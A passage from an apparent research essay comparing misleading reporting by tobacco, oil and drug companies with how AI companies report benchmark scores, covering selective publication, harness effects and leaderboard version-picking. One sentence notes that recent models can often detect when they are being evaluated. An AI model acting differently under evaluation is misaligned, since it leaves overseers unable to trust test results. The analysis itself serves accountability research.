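The same companies oversold their product. As smokers grew anxious about their health in the 1950s, they promoted filters as protection. Lorillard advertised the filter on its Kent cigarettes as a great health advance, although the filter contained asbestos. "Light" and "low-tar" brands, promoted with the same promise, grew popular from the 1960s, and by 2005 they made up 83.5% of US cigarette sales.

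The tar figures came from a machine that smoked every cigarette the same way. People who switched to low-tar brands often took bigger or more frequent puffs, or covered the air holes in the filter with their fingers, and so inhaled far more tar than the machine measured. The companies had known for years that these cigarettes were no safer. The figures resembled a benchmark score that anyone could reproduce but that was a poor guide to how the product worked in normal use.

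The comparison with AI is loose, however. Cigarette companies exaggerated how safe their product was, so the closest parallel is an AI company exaggerating how well its safeguards work. The tobacco case is much weaker evidence that a company will exaggerate what its product can do.

### What ended the deception

Independent epidemiologists established that smoking kills, but they couldn't show what the companies had known. That evidence came from the companies' internal documents. Whistleblowers began circulating some of them in the mid-1990s. Many more came out in 1998 through the settlement of a lawsuit by Minnesota and a health insurer, and through the Master Settlement Agreement between the largest companies and 52 state and territory attorneys general. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments due in the agreement's first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion.

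On August 17, 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken civil racketeering law and conspired for decades to deceive the public (Cauvin and Stein, 2006, *Big Tobacco lied to public, judge finds*). Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*, issued in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, banned words such as "light", "mild" and "low tar" from cigarette marketing. It also forbade the companies to revive the Council for Tobacco Research, the later name of the 1953 committee. Each company had to publish corrections on the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness, light cigarettes, second-hand smoke, and how the companies had designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine.

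The order did not apply to Liggett, a smaller company that broke with the others in the 1990s by admitting that smoking causes cancer. Philip Morris announced an appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes the company and its parent calling the ruling "not supported by the law or the evidence".

The punishment was lighter and slower than the findings might suggest. An appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the government could not collect the billions of dollars it sought in the case. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, years of appeals delayed the corrections, which ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. They began about 63 years after the Frank Statement.

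### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Tobacco companies denied harm that doctors could already count. Exxon's case is more useful to a forecaster, because the harm from global warming was mostly still to come. In 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, showed the company's management committee a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than it had been in at least 150,000 years.

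In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They found 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003, in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside work. Supran and colleagues digitised the graphs and compared the projected warming with actual temperatures up to 2019.

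They counted a projection as accurate if the uncertainty in projected and actual warming could explain the gap between them. Ten of the 16 projections passed, and 12 passed after a correction for those that had missed because they assumed the wrong amount of carbon dioxide. The share that passed ranged from 63% to 83% depending on the method. Bommasani and colleagues describe this as "63%-83% accuracy", which is misleading because the range is the share of projections that passed, not how close each one came.

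A "skill score" compares a projection's error with the error of guessing that temperatures won't change. If the no-change guess is wrong by 0.6°C and the projection by 0.2°C, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or 67%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than the no-change guess scores below zero. The company's projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. On average, the company projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, and those scientists projected 0.19°C.

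Exxon's executives gave the public a different impression. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make "reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. Two years later he said nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide. In 1982 Exxon's own model had put the difference at 1.3°C.

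The company's scientists reported uncertainty to their managers, and their margin of error was 21%, a little wider than the 16% of independent researchers. But that range did not include zero warming. They also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the UN's climate panel announced that scientists had detected it. In 2004, the company still claimed that uncertainty prevented any objective measure of the human role.

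According to Bommasani and colleagues, the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, also played down the risk from warming in a 1980 booklet. Six months earlier, an engineer had warned the institute's private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, so Exxon's executives contradicted research that anyone could look up, whereas tobacco companies kept theirs secret. Supran and colleagues also had a side in the dispute. Two of the three had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) quotes Supran calling the work "the nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's denials. This interest deserves as much wariness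 as a company's, but readers can check the arithmetic because the documents and the temperature records are public. The comparison with other scientists' forecasts also relies on scores that a different team calculated.

A forecaster in 2000 would have made accurate predictions by relying on Exxon's scientists and poor ones by relying on its chief executive. Exxon wanted accurate forecasts for its own planning, whatever it told everyone else, so what a company plans for in private deserves more weight than its public statements. But the forecaster didn't need Exxon's files, because university and government scientists had published equally good projections.

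### How far AI companies resemble them

Bommasani and colleagues drew on the histories of the tobacco and oil industries for their advice on AI, but said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Some readers of their draft thought the comparison unfair. They pointed out that AI companies have been more forthcoming than either industry was, since they publish safety reports, pay outsiders to attack their models, and in some cases release models that anyone can download.

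Like tobacco companies, AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own products. Outsiders are in one way worse off than they were with Exxon, because universities could build climate models as good as the company's but cannot afford to train AI models like those the leading companies sell. Publishing the evidence may not be enough, since tobacco companies confused the public even when good evidence was available, so Bommasani and colleagues also want independent checks on what companies claim.

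Some AI companies also publicise the worst things their products might do, whether or not they do so because it sells. Anthropic told investors that AI could lead to human extinction, while the sponsors of the Frank Statement denied a danger that was already killing their customers. This difference applies mainly to future catastrophes. A company can be frank about those and still play down the harm its chatbot is doing to lonely users this year. AI companies would be most likely to behave like tobacco companies when discussing present harm, because it exposes them to lawsuits and lost customers in the near term.

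Tobacco researchers could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers, yet more than a decade passed between the first strong studies and the Surgeon General's report. AI researchers can do something similar for harms that already happen, such as scams, false statements and breaches of privacy, but they have no deaths to count from a model that escapes human control. The oil case is closer because Exxon's scientists were also forecasting harm, but they could work from well-understood physics, and later readers could check their forecasts against measured temperatures. Nobody can forecast an AI catastrophe as reliably. A company that gives a low estimate may therefore be sincerely wrong, which is a much less likely explanation for what cigarette makers were saying by 1969.

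Outsiders can also test a released AI model within hours, whereas a smoker in 1954 could not measure what a cigarette would do over 30 years. This makes it harder to deceive people about what a model does in a short conversation. Testing helps less with models that companies keep for internal use, or with harms that build up slowly and show up only when researchers follow users for years. Recent models can also often detect when someone is evaluating them, a problem that cigarettes never posed for testers.

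The tobacco companies were also unusually united, giving the public much the same message for decades. AI companies contradict one another in public, as when OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's warnings as marketing. This rivalry makes a shared deception harder to keep up, although Liggett competed with the other tobacco companies and still went along with theirs in silence for 40 years.

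Outsiders have seen far fewer internal files from AI companies than from tobacco companies, so the lack of a memo like the one from 1969 is only weak evidence that AI companies are honest. Critics of the tobacco industry in 1990 had seen few such memos either, but they could compare the companies' public claims with independent research, which by 1964 was enough to show that the claims were wrong.

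## How far did drug companies' selective reporting mislead doctors?

Outsiders learned what tobacco companies had left out only when lawsuits made the companies' files public. Selective reporting by drug companies has been easier to study, because they must give trial results to a government regulator even if they never publish them. Researchers can compare those results with what doctors read in medical journals about the same trials to measure how skewed the published record was.

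### How the comparison works

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. It must register with the FDA every trial it plans to use in its application and submit a protocol that specifies how it will collect and analyse the data. The protocol also names the primary outcome, the result that determines whether the trial succeeds. After the trial, the company must report the results of the planned analysis and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse again. This makes it hard to hide a failed trial from the FDA or replace a disappointing outcome with a better one.

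Journals don't have that power over a company. The company and its researchers decide whether to write up a trial and which result to put first, and editors decide what to print.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records with the published literature for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA's records covered 74 trials with 12,564 adult patients. For the eight older drugs, the team used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

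They then looked for a journal article on each trial. If they found none through databases and reference lists, they asked the company, in the end by certified letter. Few articles named a primary outcome, so the team assumed readers would think the first comparison of drug and placebo in the results was the most important.

### What became of 74 trials

The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. In a positive trial, the drug beat the placebo on the primary outcome by more than chance would readily explain. A typical questionable trial did not show such a difference on its primary outcome but did on several others.

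| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's view | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have counted 48 successes, or 94%, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. The 11 misleading articles all covered trials that had failed on their primary outcome. Nine omitted that outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favorable result.

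Turner and colleagues also compared how well the drugs seemed to work. They used the effect size, which is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data.

When the team used the FDA's results for only the trials that had reached a journal, the effect size was 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the extra 0.10 came from leaving out unpublished trials, and the other 0.04 came from how authors wrote up the published ones.

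The difference between effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.41 is small for a patient. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs improved them by about 2.5 points more than placebo did, compared with 3.3 points in the published trials. Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo in its pooled trials. The journals misled doctors much more about how dependably the drugs worked, because about half of all the trials failed but almost all the published ones appeared to succeed.

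An attentive reader could have suspected this without the FDA's files. Even if the true effect were the inflated 0.41, a trial of 150 patients, about the usual size, split evenly between drug and placebo, would reach statistical significance only about 71% of the time. So around 15 of the 51 published trials should have failed, but only three appeared to. At the FDA's figure of 0.31, the success rate would be about 48%, close to what the agency saw. An almost unbroken run of successes is a warning sign, though this check is rough, and Turner and colleagues warned that no known statistical test reliably detects selective reporting.

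The inflation also varied between drugs, from 11% to 69%. Sertraline (Zoloft) had a larger effect size than escitalopram (Lexapro) in the journals, 0.42 to 0.36, but a smaller one in the FDA's data, 0.26 to 0.31. Gaps this small may be chance. Still, a doctor who took a quarter off every published figure would have had the right average but ranked these two drugs in the opposite order from the FDA's data.

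Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the failed trials went unpublished because companies didn't submit them or because editors rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials, so a few of the trials they counted as unpublished had probably appeared in some form. Editors' preference for positive results is a weaker excuse for the nine articles that omitted the primary outcome, because the people who ran those trials had committed to that outcome in advance.

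### Newer antidepressants

Turner repeated the exercise with different colleagues in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), which covered four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA again judged half the trials positive, and journals published all 15 of those as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published openly as failures and six were not published. The last two appeared only in a joint article, which opened with a positive result and used a different method from the one planned to account for patients who had dropped out.

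Journals openly reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials of the newer drugs, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The 2022 team counted four of 37 older trials as openly reported, compared with three of 36 in the 2008 article. The newer drugs' effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. That gap of 0.05 was half the 0.10 gap for the older drugs, but as a percentage of the FDA figure it had narrowed by only about a third, from 32% to 21%.

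When the team restricted the analysis to doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap disappeared, and the figure was 0.33 in both records. This offers limited reassurance, because the FDA approves the doses that do best in trials, so the restriction removes many of the results that a company would most want to hide.

Most of the improvement came from two drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, for which journals reported every trial openly. Reporting on vilazodone was as bad as anything from the 1990s. Journals published both successful trials and none of the five unsuccessful ones, which raised the drug's apparent effect from 0.16 to 0.28. An industry's average can therefore improve while some companies keep reporting selectively.

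### Company money and favourable results

Antidepressants could be a special case, because depression is hard to measure and trials often fail even when the drug works. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers drugs and medical devices more broadly, using 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors.

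Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report benefit results that favoured the product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 in 100 company studies would. Company studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the slant came from how authors summarised their results.

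Company studies reported reassuring results on harm 1.37 times as often as independent ones, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true figure could have been anywhere from a third less often to nearly three times as often. Lundh and colleagues called the harm results similar, but the estimate rests on four papers of very low quality and is not evidence that companies report harm fairly.

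The usual checks on a study's methods could not explain why company-sponsored studies leaned toward the sponsor's drug. Those studies were better than others at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets the drug. Bero, a co-author, had found a similar lean in tobacco research.

The link between funding and favourable conclusions was far weaker than in tobacco research. If half of independent studies reach a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2, compared with the 88 that Barnes and Bero found for reviews of passive smoking. Part of this smaller gap may be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work. Most drugs on the market do some good, whereas tobacco companies had no honest way to conclude that smoke was harmless.

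### Heart attacks left out

Turner and colleagues measured only how well drugs seemed to work, but they pointed to the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, as a case of selective reporting on safety. Its main trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. The New England Journal of Medicine published the results in November 2000. The article based its heart attack rates on 17 cases among patients on Vioxx and four among those on naproxen, leaving out three more cases on Vioxx.

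The journal's editors published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, in December 2005. They had learned from a lawsuit memo that at least two of the authors knew of the three heart attacks more than four months before the paper was published. The authors replied that the heart attacks happened after the date they had planned to stop counting heart problems. They had kept counting stomach problems, where Vioxx did better, for about a month longer.

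The omission changed the comparison from 20 heart attacks on Vioxx against four on naproxen to 17 against four, so even the published figures contained a clear warning. The paper's suggestion that naproxen might have protected patients' hearts probably did more damage, because it made Vioxx look harmless. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx as on placebo.

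### Study 329

The best-documented case of harm missing from published results is a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in teenagers. SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline, ran the trial, known as Study 329, in the 1990s. The study randomly assigned 275 depressed patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo. The 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

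*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial using the company's data and the trial's original protocol. Paroxetine showed no statistically significant benefit over placebo on either primary outcome or on any secondary outcome in the protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference could easily have been due to chance, and it was below the four points that the protocol had set as the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

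These numbers agreed with the company's own internal report on the trial. The 2001 article looked better because it included four extra outcomes that were not in the protocol, and these were the only ones on which it reported a significant benefit. The company said it had chosen them about two months before anyone knew which treatment each patient had received. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for a document to confirm this but never got one. The internal report compared the groups on 28 measures. If paroxetine had no effect and the measures were independent, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one comparison with placebo would look significant. Measures of depression are related, so the real chance was lower, but a false positive on one makes false positives on the others more likely.

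The harm figures depended on how people classified what had happened to the patients. The company's coding system put most suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability", a phrase that suggests moodiness. The number of patients counted as showing suicidal or self-harming behaviour changed as follows.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
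| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

In all three counts, the rate on paroxetine was roughly five times the rate on placebo or more, so readers of the 2001 article could already have seen the warning if they knew what the label meant. The larger count made the difference much harder to dismiss as chance. If paroxetine made no difference, its patients would have at least five of six such cases about one time in eight, but at least 11 of 13 only about one time in 80.

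Grouping also hid harm, because the article counted psychiatric problems together with headaches and dizziness as "nervous system" events. There were 115 of these on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two. Without the headaches and dizziness, which are common on placebo as well, the figures are 61 and 15, a ratio of about four. The article also left out events that affected fewer than 5% of patients, which removes most of the rare and serious ones.

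The reanalysis has weaknesses too. Three of the suicidal cases could be coded differently. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that two members of the team had worked as an expert witness or paid analyst for people suing drug companies. The team guarded against bias by coding events without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and made its data available to others. GlaxoSmithKline maintained that the 2001 article reflected the authors' "honestly-held views" and was not misleading.

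According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications company drafted the article with limited input from the named authors, and SmithKline Beecham then sent it to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to teenagers, a use that the FDA never approved. This account relies on documents released in a lawsuit, and the named authors have denied that the article was ghostwritten.

The penalties came late. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting Paxil for teenagers, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that by April 2026 a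 judge had dismissed the suit and the journal's review was unfinished. Other researchers had cited the article 451 times by late 2025, some approvingly.

Selective reporting went beyond Study 329. Le Noury and colleagues cite a comparison of journal articles with the companies' fuller summaries for 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs. The articles left out 94 of 151 deaths and 8 of 15 suicides.

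### Did the remedies work?

Governments and journals have tried to prevent selective reporting in three ways: trial registration, compulsory posting of results, and the FDA's own analysis of raw data. Researchers publicly register a trial and its primary outcome before it starts, so that anyone can see if the trial goes unreported or the outcome changes. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few companies used it until the leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would refuse unregistered trials. In 2007 Congress made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results whether or not a journal published them. The FDA was doing its own analysis of raw data long before either rule.

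The most striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials in advance, but had registered all of the later ones before publishing.

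Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to choose a headline result afterwards, as under the old rules, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have claimed success, depending on how far those 12 overlap with the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the 57% success rate before 2000.

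The drop has other possible explanations. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, since about the same share of trials used placebos in both periods. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that new treatments had less to add. The trials' primary outcomes had also changed. By a count from their list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later 25, and these are easier to change than the number of deaths. But among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, successes still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

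Kaplan and Irvin said they had not proved that registration caused the fall. An 8% success rate is also low for large trials, since *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 very large ones. Registration probably explains a good part of the fall, and something particular to heart disease may explain the rest. The government paid for these trials, so the result provides little direct evidence about companies. It does suggest that researchers without a product to sell also pick flattering outcomes when nothing stops them.

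The newer antidepressants give a more direct test of whether registration makes a trial hard to bury. Turner and colleagues' 2022 list has a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 reached a journal, though two appeared only in the misleading joint article. Six of the eight trials without a registry number were never published. Registration may have made the trials harder to bury, or companies may have registered the trials they already meant to publish because journals required it.

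Compulsory posting of trial results helps people who look for them. GlaxoSmithKline had to put the results of all its trials online, so Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014), in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, could work from every paroxetine trial the company had sponsored, published or not. But compliance with the 2007 law has been poor. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that companies and other sponsors had run up more than $5 billion in fines that the government had not collected. Many journals were still publishing trials registered late or not at all.

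The FDA's access to raw data protected its own decisions better than it protected doctors. The agency knew about all 74 of the older antidepressant trials, while doctors were reading about 51 of them. Raw data can also be altered. In June 2026 the New England Journal of Medicine retracted its article on the main trial of Tavneos, Amgen's drug for a rare disease. According to The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*, the FDA had found that results for nine patients were altered and that some researchers knew who was taking the drug. The agency had approved Tavneos in October 2021, so the problem took more than four years to surface. At the time of the retraction, the drug was still on sale and Amgen was having outside researchers reassess the trial's results.

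### What carries over to AI

Turner and colleagues could calculate the 32% figure only because the FDA had a list of every trial. No regulator yet holds a full register of the tests AI companies run on their models, so nobody can calculate the same figure for AI. Using the drug companies' figure for AI would be a mistake, because it varied sixfold between drugs for the same illness.

The lesson of Study 329 matters most for harm that emerges slowly or only inside an AI company, because outsiders can repeat many capability tests themselves. The company chooses how to label what goes wrong in its own tests, and a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell whether a mild label covers something serious. Le Noury and colleagues had to go back to individual patients' records to check the labels in Study 329, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the full transcript of what a model did.

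A register of AI tests would be harder to design than a register of drug trials, because a drug trial takes years and follows one protocol, while an AI company can run thousands of tests in a week and change them as it goes. If a regulator kept the register to itself, the public would be in the same position as doctors in the 1990s, who relied on journals when prescribing while the FDA kept the full results in its files.

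## Do AI companies overstate what their models can do now?

Anyone who pays for access to an AI model can usually repeat a benchmark on it, which probably helps keep companies' scores close to what outsiders get. Companies have much more freedom to choose which tests to report, which version of a model to enter, how to compare it with rivals, and what to say a score means.

### When outsiders repeat the test

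GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology, written so that non-experts can't easily find the answers online. Epoch AI, a research organisation that benchmarks new models, took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
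| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed.

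To check whether a gap was more than chance, Epoch AI divided it by the standard error of its own score, which measures how far chance might have moved that score. For GPT-5, the ratio was 1.2 divided by 2.2, or 0.55. Chance alone produces a ratio beyond 2, in either direction, less than one time in 20. None of the eight ratios went beyond 1, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation was rare.

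This test would miss a small exaggeration. To count as significant, GPT-5's published score would have had to be 4.3 points too high, and Claude Opus 4.1's 6.3 points. Pooling the eight models is more precise. Their published scores averaged 0.7 points above Epoch AI's, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. So the results rule out an average inflation of five points on this benchmark, but not two points. They also cover only one famous benchmark and one model per developer, and none of the models is from 2026.

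A broader comparison, *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue 2026), found a larger gap. This project for the research fellowship SPAR collected 194 cases in which a developer and an outsider had scored the same model on the same benchmark, across 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. The project's methods page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, calls an example with a 0.2-point gap typical of the average, but the 5.0 figure is more likely to be right because two other pages of the project give it, one with the confidence interval.

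Even so, 5.0 points is a shaky estimate. Donahue's own audit listed 27 problems with the method. Donahue also used a language model to match the names of models and benchmarks, and to judge whether two testers had used the same method when the records left this unclear. Records seldom give enough detail to tell. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of these settings, while outsiders gave about a sixth of them.

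In the data that Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% of model-measure pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. That count doesn't account for chance variation or show whose score was higher.

### Why honest testers disagree

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and manages its memory. The harness has little effect on scores for multiple-choice questions but a large effect on scores for agents, which work through many steps. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

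Outside testers' mistakes can also make a model look worse than it is. When Epoch AI ran open models through various hosting services, some services cut answers short or returned nothing, and each failure counted as a wrong answer. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark depending only on how the tester connected to the model. Part of Donahue's five-point gap therefore probably comes from outsiders failing to get the models' full performance, and the developer's score may be the better measure of what a model can do at its best.

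GPT-6 Astra is an extreme case. OpenAI's launch post of September 3, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, Astra did score 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep.

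The lower figure, 62.7%, is still an enormous advance, though The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treated it as a debunking. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The launch post led with 99.9%, which is a fair measure of how well Astra can do with the best support, but 62.7% is the right number for comparing Astra with models tested on the standard harness.

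### Choosing which tests to show

A company can mislead with accurate scores by choosing which ones to report. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements that cited any benchmark.

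A buyer comparing two companies' models may find few tests that both companies report. A model that is only as good as a rival's will still win some tests by luck, and with more than 200 benchmarks to choose from, a company can report the ones its model won and hardly needs to invent results.

Much of this variety has innocent causes. Image models and programming models need different tests, and developers drop old benchmarks once every good model gets nearly full marks. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, which may give results that the announcements omit. Above all, outsiders can't see which tests a company ran but didn't report, because there is no register like the FDA's list of drug trials. The dataset shows that developers have ample opportunity to pick flattering tests, but it would look much the same if they mostly chose in good faith.

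Companies also label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench is a programming test by its creators' description, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it as one. Others called it a reasoning test, so a chart headed "reasoning" may show programming scores. xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Companies increasingly cite tests that they wrote themselves. OpenAI's 2025 announcements featured ten of its own tests. A company that knows what its customers do may well write a better test than a university could, but it also knows what its model is good at, and outsiders may be unable to run the test. Companies also keep citing benchmarks after flaws are reported. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam,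 a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the mentions of the test in 2025 announcements came after that report.

### Entering many versions and keeping the best

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site had let a few companies enter unnamed versions of a model, see how each did, and publish only the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic groups tested none.

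Since every score contains some luck, the best of many scores tends to be too high. To see how much luck mattered, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of the same small model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models from other companies or groups ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places each time.

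The size of the effect with more versions is less clear. Singh and colleagues estimate the gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points in one place, but the gain from 20 versions at about 50 in another. On the Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%. Some of the gain is also real, because the versions in their simulation differ in quality and a company may release the best one. They never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not show that picking the best version inflated Meta's published score. Most of them worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, and they disclosed this.

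Companies with more exposure on the Arena also got more of its users' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A model can therefore climb the leaderboard by learning what Arena users like.

Of the cases in this record, Meta's conduct over Llama 4 comes closest to a company misreporting its results. Reports in 2025 accused Meta of publishing scores from an internal version that the public could not get, which Meta denied. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap of the eight models in Epoch AI's comparison, but the gap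 was 2.8 points, small enough to be due to chance.

### Comparing with rivals

Launch posts usually claim that a model is better than its competitors. This is harder to establish than a score, because a fair comparison runs every model under the same conditions. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Only eight reports reran the rival models under one setup, while 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Language models classified the reports and a script checked that every quotation was genuine, but individual counts may still be slightly off. The sample also leaves out closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT.

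If the harness alone can change GPT-5's score by as much as 11%, a company can show a clear lead over a rival model that is no worse than its own by tuning the harness for its own model and copying the rival's score from a test that used a standard harness.

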